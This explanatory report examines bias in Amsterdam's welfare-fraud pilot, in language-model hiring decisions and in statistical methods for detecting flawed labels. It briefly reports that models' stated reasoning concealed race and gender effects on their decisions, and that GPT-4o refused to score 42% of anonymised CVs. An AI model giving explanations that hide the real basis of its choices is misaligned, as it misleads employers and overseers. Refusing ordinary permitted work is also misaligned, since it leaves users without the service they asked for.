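Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to test and improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

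Some critics had objected to the project before the pilot. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates argued in March 2022 that the experiment threatened people's rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

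When the project ended, the decisions went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a later letter to the city council, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to learn whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also show how often errors occur among people caseworkers would not have chosen to investigate, which Smart Check's training data could not show.

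## Do language models' hiring biases come from pretraining or from post-training?

Recent language models that screen job applications tend to favour women and Black candidates slightly over equally qualified men and white candidates. Experiments on human employers have found the opposite racial bias. Developers may have gone too far in trying to remove prejudice during post-training, which would be a correction-induced bias. Or the models may have learned the preference from their pretraining text, which would be a source-data bias.

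Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can give both versions the same CVs and compare the results, a comparison Amsterdam did not have for its pilot. But a bias that appears during post-training is correction-induced only if a step meant to reduce bias caused it.

### The human baseline

Researchers measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then counting the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that in Boston and Chicago, applications with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and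 found a gap of 1.6 points.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) takes its baseline from a review of 169 experiments in several countries. In those experiments, employers gave 32% fewer positive replies to Black applicants than to white ones, 41% fewer to disabled applicants than to others, and 4% more to women than to men. The choice of baseline matters because the experiment by Kline and colleagues implies only about 9% fewer replies for Black applicants.

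### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of candidates

Gao and colleagues repeated the American experiments with language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Each of 14 models had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

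GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. It treated both candidates alike in the other 94%.

| Model | Release | Group with more interviews | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black | 0.61 |
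| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear difference | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear difference | 0.14 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, although two of those results could easily be due to chance when so many models are tested. In the gender test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

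Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they did not test this. Only one model represents 2023, and it had also gone through post-training. The later models also differ from it in pretraining text and size. Size alone might affect the bias, since the smaller Llama model strongly favoured Black candidates and the larger one did not.

By contrast, *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gender or racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo or in two later OpenAI models. The researchers asked 12 models to rate from 1 to 10 how well CVs matched jobs. They analysed the ratings with a statistical method that sets weak effects to zero, so they could have missed a gap as small as two percentage points.

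Iso and colleagues found bias in the first Llama model, by gender in about 60% of occupations and by race in about 80%. That model was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Later Llama models matched candidates to jobs far better and showed little bias by gender or race, but some scored candidates differently depending on the type of college they attended.

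### The same models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. They tested 20 models with post-training and nine without, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the skills, education and experience the job requires. Each candidate's CV had eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

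The researchers estimated how much each characteristic affected these choices using the equation

log(P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)) = Σ *β* × (difference between *i* and *j*).

The sum covers sex, race, disability, qualifications and the order of the CVs. If two candidates differ in only one characteristic, the model chooses the one who has it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)), so a *β* of zero means an even chance.

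Across the 20 post-trained models, women had 13% higher odds of selection than otherwise identical men, about the same benefit as an extra year of education. Black candidates had 8% higher odds than white ones. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Disabled candidates had 6% lower odds than others, though some models favoured them.

Ten of the post-trained models had a published version from before post-training. The estimates for these ten pairs imply the following choices between otherwise identical candidates.

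| Choice | Before post-training | After post-training | Growth in *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 396% |
| Black candidate over white | 50.5% | 52.4% | 413% |
| Disabled candidate over non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | 152% |

The percentage increases are large because the initial effects were tiny. Even after post-training, a woman would win only about three more of every 100 such choices than with no bias. Small biases can still affect many people if many employers use similar models.

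Candidates without work experience fared worse. Their CVs had no job descriptions to show their general skills. For these candidates, the advantage for women in post-trained models was about 30% smaller, and the penalty for disability was about 70% larger. The advantage for Black candidates was about 20% smaller, but that change could be due to chance.

### Did post-training add a bias or bring one out?

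The comparison shows that post-training changed the models' choices, but not that an attempt to correct bias caused the change. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, whatever the candidates' qualifications. Post-training made them respond much more strongly to nearly everything, as the values of *β* for the ten pairs show.

| Characteristic | *β* before | *β* after | After divided by before |
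|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Better grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |
| Better general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |

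A model that mostly guesses will show any preference it has only weakly. If post-training only made the models guess less, every *β* would grow by the same factor. The *β* values for qualifications grew by factors of 3.4 to 4.5. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by a factor of about five, but their starting values are so uncertain that they could have grown by the same factor as the qualifications.

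Post-training increased the disability penalty between otherwise equal candidates, but it increased the effect of every qualification more, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications. Before post-training, a disabled candidate would have needed about 1.6 more years of education to have an even chance against an otherwise identical candidate who wasn't disabled. Afterwards, 0.9 years would have been enough.

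These figures fit the explanation that pretraining set the direction of the biases and post-training made them strong enough to affect decisions. They do not rule out that bias corrections added to the advantages for women and Black candidates. The study of chatbots' harsher judgments of men left the same question open, because it also compared models only before and after all of post-training.

Wang and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 110,000 of its 2.2 million sample conversations concern safety. Of these, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap between disability and the other two is larger in conversations that argue for a group's equality, which are 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race.

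This pattern would make sense if such conversations taught the model to favour the groups they defend. But it rests on three groups and one developer's data, and the safety conversations are only about 5% of the total. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model without those conversations to see whether the advantages shrink, which would be a direct test.

The researchers also changed one label in a CV, such as "male" to "female", and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. In the last stage of processing in the largest Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted the label's effect by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. These shifts are consistent with the model's choices and show where in the processing the groups diverge, but not which training examples caused the divergence.

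### One model at four stages

Olmo 3's developers published the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a bias grows. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version to write about fictional workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt did not state the worker's gender, they used another model to infer it from the story.

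| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a female character compared with the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large amounts of text | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sample answers | 2.31 |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can mark | 3.14 |

If the pretrained model made half of the workers in some occupation women, these odds would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76% after the three stages of post-training. The largest increase came with the first stage. The estimates for the three stages overlap, so the further increases are less certain.

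Part of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt. The pretrained model could not follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue. They asked the later versions to write a story about someone.

Post-training raised the number of women across occupations but left the stereotyped differences between occupations largely in place. In all versions combined, the odds of a female character, compared with those for an artist, were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter. The pretrained model already made more workers female than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations that the researchers checked, which is further evidence that the lean towards women did not start in post-training.

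The sample answers do not easily explain the increase. Words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. If the model had just copied these proportions, it should have written about more men. Gadhia and colleagues did not look for the cause in the preference data. Their study was also of stories, and a model that writes about more female engineers will not necessarily hire more of them.

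### Realistic job advertisements

A short instruction not to discriminate can make a model look fair in a simple test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the gap between Black and white candidates was close to zero when the prompt contained only a CV, a simple job and an instruction against bias. This fairness often disappeared when they made the task more like real hiring by adding a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

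When given details from Meta, three commercial models chose Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. Adding these details widened the gap from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open model. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

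The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the instructions also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them would have seen no sign of the bias. This was true even in a test of 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

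Karvonen and Marks then corrected the bias inside the open models. A model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers averaged these numbers for examples about white people and for examples about Black people, and took the difference between the averages as the model's "race direction". They did the same for gender. They then changed each list *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

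where *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 5 along the race direction and the other averages 3, for example, every CV gets a value of 4.

This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on a general test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Setting the value to zero, as some earlier corrections did, left some models unable to give valid answers.

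The result shows that the models' decisions depended on internal information about race and gender. The researchers did not compare models before and after post-training, so it is unclear when the models learned to use this information. Every test also included an instruction against bias, which could itself have contributed to the gaps.

### Japanese CVs

An experiment in Japan suggests that models favour women even without such an instruction. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American CVs to a standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10, with all instructions in Japanese.

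Women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men with the same CV. The difference was largest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most of Japan's management jobs, so the models were not simply copying Japanese employers' preferences.

Telling the models to ignore names and gender lowered the average difference only to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the difference, because the male and female versions were then identical. In practice, other details in a CV can still reveal a candidate's group, as the college example shows. Removing the names also led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the CVs.

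Hoffstedde and colleagues think post-training contributes to the bias, but acknowledge that their design cannot show this. Their results do suggest that the preference for women is not limited to American job applications.

### Biases about countries and faulty reasoning

Evidence on other biases shows that post-training can introduce a strong preference unrelated to correcting prejudice. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out the effects of both.

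Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China before post-training, but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. It was the only one of the seven models that ended up clearly in favour of China. Post-training moved the answers of six of the seven towards the developer's own country or region, but with so few models, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

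Some hiring biases could also come from parts of post-training that were not meant to correct bias. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their questions may not reveal every bias a pretrained model has, and the hiring tests have the same problem.

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to swap the post-training data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two pretrained models on either their own set of sample answers or the other model's set, repeating each combination three times.

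Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same sample answers, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the sample answers. Post-training still affected how strongly a bias appeared. In one of the models, T5, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable rose from about zero to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1.

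Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of models' cognitive biases and that post-training modifies them. Their experiment trained models on sample answers, without the preference training that developers often use to discourage offensive replies. Cognitive biases may also behave differently from biases about race or gender, which developers try to reduce.

The study of repeated answers to requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" also suggests that lasting preferences come from pretraining. Vo and colleagues compared Olmo 3's favourite answers before and after the first step of post-training. The two versions agreed 62% of the time for the answers that best survived rewording, compared with 21% for those that survived least. Further training also reduced the frequency of lasting preferences by less, 4.5 percentage points compared with 10.3 for preferences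 that depended on the wording.

### Stereotypes that names do not reveal

A model that favours Black candidates when it sees a name or a stated race may still penalise the way some Black people write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and standard American English. In one version of the test, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might do, and how a court should treat the writer.

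The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They sentenced imaginary murderers to death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

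Hofmann and colleagues tested whether post-training reduced bias by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with Black people or with African American English, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the model saw | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
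| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more positive, while the hidden ones did not change significantly. The researchers describe a growing gap between the two, which is due to the improvement in the open stereotypes. They suggest that the people who give feedback recognise open racism but overlook prejudice about dialect. If so, the remaining harm comes from bias in the source data that the correction did not remove. The correction can still do indirect harm if a company tests only for open racism and concludes that the model is safe to use.

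These results cover models only up to GPT-4, and newer models may treat the dialect differently. An audit that changes only names can miss discrimination, because an applicant with a typically Black name might gain a small advantage from the name and lose more from the dialect of their cover letter.

Researchers can also use word associations to look for hidden stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which a model matches each word in a list with one of two groups. The score is the sum of the shares of each kind of word that the model matches with the stereotyped group, minus 1. A model that matched 80% of career words with men and 70% of family words with women would score 0.5, while a model with no preference would score about zero. In the study, letting models reason before they answered reduced these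 biases only in some cases.

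## How can one tell whether the source data are flawed?

Amsterdam's investigation records fitted three explanations, and it was impossible to tell from the records alone which was right. Most checks on source data therefore use something from outside the data, such as an independent measurement, a random assignment or an explicit assumption about the missing facts. An investigator would usually run these checks in this order.

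| Check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Trace how people produced the record | Knowledge of the institution |
| 2. Compare scores with trusted labels | Outcomes measured independently, at least for a sample |
| 3. Compare how often decisions about each group succeed | Decisions and their results |
| 4. Estimate the outcomes that nobody observed | Similar cases that went to strict and lenient decision-makers |
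| 5. Compare the quality of the inputs | Each person's group and, ideally, trusted labels |
| 6. Calculate how much hidden error would change the verdict | Only the existing data and a range of assumptions |

### Trace how people produced the record

The investigator starts by writing down what the model should predict, what its label records, and everyone whose choices affected the label. Wang and colleagues apply this step in their hospital checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals want to know who needs more care, but readmission records show only who received it. Readmission also depends on insurance, willingness to seek help and what local hospitals can offer, so a sick patient who stays at home is recorded the same way as one who has recovered. Wang and colleagues considered the label a possible problem in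 all four models. None of the outside tests of these models had compared Black patients with white ones.

Another warning sign is that a model relies on inputs that seem unrelated to the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries helped to predict strokes. People with these entries in their records often see doctors, which suggests that the stroke label partly recorded who got a diagnosis.

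This step takes little effort and helps in choosing the later checks. If someone decided who would have an outcome at all, as a judge does by releasing a defendant, the labels are selective. If someone decided what to write down, as Amsterdam's staff did, the recorded answers need checking. But a list of possible errors does not show whether they happened or how large they are.

### Compare scores with trusted labels

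The most direct check uses trusted labels, a smaller set of outcomes measured independently of the suspected bias. The investigator draws a random sample from each group, including people the system would not normally select, and measures everyone's true outcome in the same way. People with equal scores should have equal outcomes on average, whatever their group.

Running the same comparison on the recorded outcomes helps, because the two results together indicate the source of an error. Suppose groups A and B both contain people with a predicted risk of 30%.

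| Recorded outcome (A, B) | True outcome (A, B) | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | 30%, 40% | The label |
| 30%, 40% | 30%, 40% | The inputs or the model |
| 30%, 40% | 30%, 30% | The label, which makes a sound score look biased |

The health-cost algorithm belongs in the first row because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients but understated how ill Black patients were. In the third row, an investigator with only the records would find a bias that does not exist, and correcting for it would introduce bias.

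Comparing a model's accuracy between groups can miss biased labels. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* that models of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness predicted about equally well for Black and white patients, even though the two cost labels were biased.

Trusted labels are often scarce. With 200 people from each group at a true risk of 30%, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups' observed rates by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points with 1,000 from each group. Trusted labels can also be biased. Crime surveys depend on respondents' candour, and random welfare checks would still depend on the judgement of the staff who do them.

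### Compare how often decisions succeed

Without trusted labels, an investigator can still use decisions whose outcomes show whether they were right, such as police searches, which either find contraband or do not. The economist Gary Becker proposed using such outcomes to detect double standards, a method now called the *outcome test*. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence. The simpler *benchmark test* compares how often police search each group, but it cannot account for anything that officers saw and did not record.

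*The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) applied both tests to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated risk at which officers search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
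| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Both tests suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. The tests give different results for Asian drivers, whom officers searched less often but less successfully.

The outcome test can mislead when risk is spread differently in each group. An officer's standard is the lowest risk at which the officer would search someone, but the success rate is an average over everyone searched. Suppose police stop 100 white and 100 Black drivers. Ten of the white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, 20 of the Black drivers have a 50% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Officers search any driver of either race who has at least a 10% chance. They search twice as many Black drivers as white drivers, and on average they find contraband in 50% of their searches of Black drivers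 and 75% of their searches of white drivers. The higher search rate and the lower success rate both suggest discrimination against Black drivers, although officers applied the same standard to everyone. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*.

Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve this problem by estimating the standards directly, and the last column of the table shows their estimates. In their *threshold test*, they assume that drivers' risks follow a flexible bell-like curve whose average and spread depend on race and police department. They then estimate the curves and search thresholds that best reproduce the observed searches and finds. Different combinations can fit a single department equally well, so they have to assume that race and department affect the curves separately. With that assumption, four racial groups in 100 departments leave 606 main quantities to estimate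 from 800 observed rates.

In Raleigh, the threshold test and the outcome test gave opposite results. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, but white drivers only when it was at least 9%, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is right, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed unusually often and would raise the overall success rate for searches of Black drivers. The researchers concede that nobody can be sure which test better describes Raleigh.

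A later method needs weaker assumptions about the shape of the curves. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that when the benchmark and outcome tests agree, their shared answer is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. When this condition holds and officers use one standard, the group with proportionally more high-risk people has both a higher search rate and a higher success rate. Raising the standard for a group lowers its search rate and raises its success rate. A group with a higher search rate but a lower success rate must therefore face a lower standard.

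The invented traffic stops break this condition because the share of drivers who are Black rises and then falls as risk increases, from 47% at a 1% risk to 100% at a 50% risk and 0% at a 75% risk. Gaebler and Goel estimated risks in real data on lending, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that the condition roughly held in all four. They also found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches when they applied their combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies.

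The combined test is inconclusive when its two parts disagree, as they did for Black and white drivers in 42 of the 100 North Carolina departments, including Raleigh. In 57 others, both parts indicated discrimination against Black drivers.

A double standard means that the search records cover different kinds of people in each group. It does not show which group a model trained on those records will favour, because that depends on the label, as Rambachan and Roth proved. These tests also include only drivers whom police have already stopped, so they cannot detect bias in the stops themselves.

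### Use lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts do not know how detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. If cases are assigned to judges almost at random, differences between judges can help researchers estimate the true rate of misconduct for each group. For each group, researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Because no judge releases everyone, they then draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

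*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated what share of white and Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. A rota had assigned the cases to 268 judges, some of whom had release rates above 90% after adjustment for court and time. The estimated misconduct rates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

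With these estimates, one can compare defendants who would have behaved the same way. The calculation below uses the study's average rates, without adjusting for court or time.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Released, and did not | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Would not (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
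| Release rate for those who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Release rate for those who would not | 86.1% | 82.3% |

Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants in both comparisons. The gap averages about 4.7 percentage points when weighted by how common misconduct is, out of a total gap of 7.2. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues estimate this average at 4.2 points, out of a total of 6.8. The other 2.6 points reflect the higher estimated risk among Black defendants.

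The result depends on where the line ends. The gap between similar defendants rises to 5.4 points if the researchers use a straight line or a simple curve instead of their more flexible one. If the estimated misconduct rate for white defendants is right, the true rate for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. The researchers also tested the method on a risk prediction that they could calculate for all defendants, including those detained. Extending the line from released defendants gave an estimate close to the true average for both groups.

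The method fills in missing outcomes but does not correct wrong ones. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants who are awaiting trial, the estimated misconduct rates will include that bias. The researchers report that their main finding held under other definitions of misconduct, which matters because under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date.

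The same design can test an algorithm. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, without using race as an input. They set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate based only on released defendants would have been 1.2 percentage points smaller. Selective labels distorted this audit only a little but reversed the ranking of patients in the heart-disease study, so an investigator cannot assume either result in advance.

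### Check the quality of the inputs

A model trained on accurate labels can still treat groups differently because of its inputs. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) shows that a bail algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Removing those differences eliminated the disparity in the New York data. The new algorithms also predicted more accurately because they corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

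The simplest check is to count missing values for each input and each group. In an example from Wang and colleagues, mortgage applicants from minorities more often have short credit histories, so predictions for them are less precise, and lenders approve fewer of their applications. The checklist also includes whether staff define and measure each input the same way for everyone. This matters because an error may not show up as a missing value, as with the unreported family histories in the colorectal cancer study.

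One can also check whether an input predicts the outcome equally well in each group. In the same study, a recorded family history predicted cancer only among white participants. Recording errors can produce such a difference. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people have a condition that raises their risk of an illness from 10% to 30%.

| Records for the group | Risk if the record shows the condition | Risk if it does not | Difference |
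|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Half of the cases missing | 30% | 12.2% | 17.8 points |
| Half of the cases missing, and 10 healthy people recorded as having the condition | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |

Here, false entries weaken the link much more than missing ones do, so an investigator who finds a weak link in one group should check a sample of positive entries as well as the blanks. A weak link does not prove poor recording, because the condition may matter less in that group. The group's labels may also be worse, so using the link to test recording works best with trusted labels.

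### Calculate how much hidden error would change the verdict

Sometimes nobody can measure the truth, even for a sample. An investigator can then work out how large the hidden error would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of *sensitivity analysis* for arrest records. Their parameter is

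*α* = true reoffending rate − recorded rearrest rate.

The parameter *α* is the share of defendants who reoffended without an arrest, whom the researchers call hidden recidivists. To simplify the main analysis, they assumed that police never arrest an innocent person and that the records for Black defendants are complete. In effect, *α* then measures how many more white reoffenders than Black ones escape arrest.

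The researchers applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data, where the difference in recorded reoffending rates (39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants) seemed to explain the unequal error rates. To test this, they set *α* to 0.12, which assumes that 12 of every 100 white defendants reoffended without being recorded. Both groups would then have a true reoffending rate of 51%. The effect on the error rates depends on the scores those 12 defendants received.

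| | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
| White, hidden recidivists all rated low risk | 29% | 60% |
| White, half rated low and half high | 16% | 48% |
| White, all rated high risk | 4% | 37% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% |

White defendants have the lower false positive rate in every case, and a larger share of white reoffenders are rated low-risk. The error rates would therefore have differed even if offending had been equal, and in most cases Fogliato and colleagues found larger gaps than those in the records.

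The evidence in favour of COMPAS was fragile too. Its defenders had shown that defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates, whatever their race. With *α* at 0.07, which means that about 15% of white reoffenders (7 out of 46) escape arrest, the score fails a standard statistical test of this property however the hidden recidivists are distributed. With *α* at 0.04, it fails for some distributions.

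Another test compares the two groups separately at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passed comfortably on the recorded data, but adding 20 hidden recidivists, all white defendants with a score of eight, was enough to make it fail. That is less than 1% of the white defendants in the data. Because the hidden recidivists are unlikely to all have the same score, the researchers also tried limiting how many could be hidden at any one level. With that limit, it took 30 to make COMPAS fail.

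Hidden errors can also make a fair score look biased. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, which would be 6.9% of all white offenders who reoffended. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records would bias a sound score.

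These results show how little error would be enough, but estimating the actual error means returning to outside evidence. Surveys suggest that white drug offenders are more likely than Black ones to escape arrest, which supports a positive *α*. For violence, the evidence described earlier shows small differences or the opposite pattern, so an analysis should also allow for hidden offences by Black defendants. The method can do this, but the range of possible answers then widens. Even with complete records for Black defendants, the ranges are wide. COMPAS's recorded AUC for white defendants is about 0.69, but with *α* at 0.12 the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51, little better than guessing, to 0.84.

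### Model the error in the label

An investigator who knows something about how the errors arise can narrow the range. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) treats the true outcome as unknown and models how it leads to the recorded one. In the paper's diabetes example, each person has an unobserved severity, and anyone whose severity is above zero has the disease. Doctors diagnose insured people at a lower severity than uninsured people, because uninsured people tend to see a doctor only when their symptoms are worse.

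If *L* is the severity that a person's age, weight and other inputs predict, a simplified version of the model is

chance of diabetes = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*))

chance of a diagnosis = 1/(1 + e^(−(*L* − *t*))),

where *t* is the extra severity needed for a diagnosis. Suppose that 6% of uninsured people with similar inputs have a diagnosis.

| Assumed value of *t* | Estimated share with diabetes |
|---|---|
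| 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

One cannot tell from the diagnoses which value of *t* is right. Mikhaeil and colleagues based their values on public-health research about undiagnosed diabetes, and report more accurate and more equitable predictions than those from a model of diagnoses alone. They also revisited the simulated example in which a model of arrests predicted crime better without the defendant's neighbourhood, and found that keeping the neighbourhood and modelling how it affects arrests worked even better. When there is little outside knowledge, they advise trying a range of values, which is another sensitivity analysis.

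### Compare several possible labels

Gulamali and colleagues developed AEquity to look for signs of a biased label in a small sample. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, and measures how quickly the reconstruction improves as the sample grows. This gives a number for each group and label, which is higher when the data are harder to learn. If Black and white patients with the same label have very different numbers, the label may apply to different kinds of patients in each group.

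The researchers tried this on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. Among those predicted to have high total costs, the numbers for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in sample size. Among those predicted to have many chronic illnesses, there was no clear difference. The method therefore supported using chronic illnesses as the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues had recommended.

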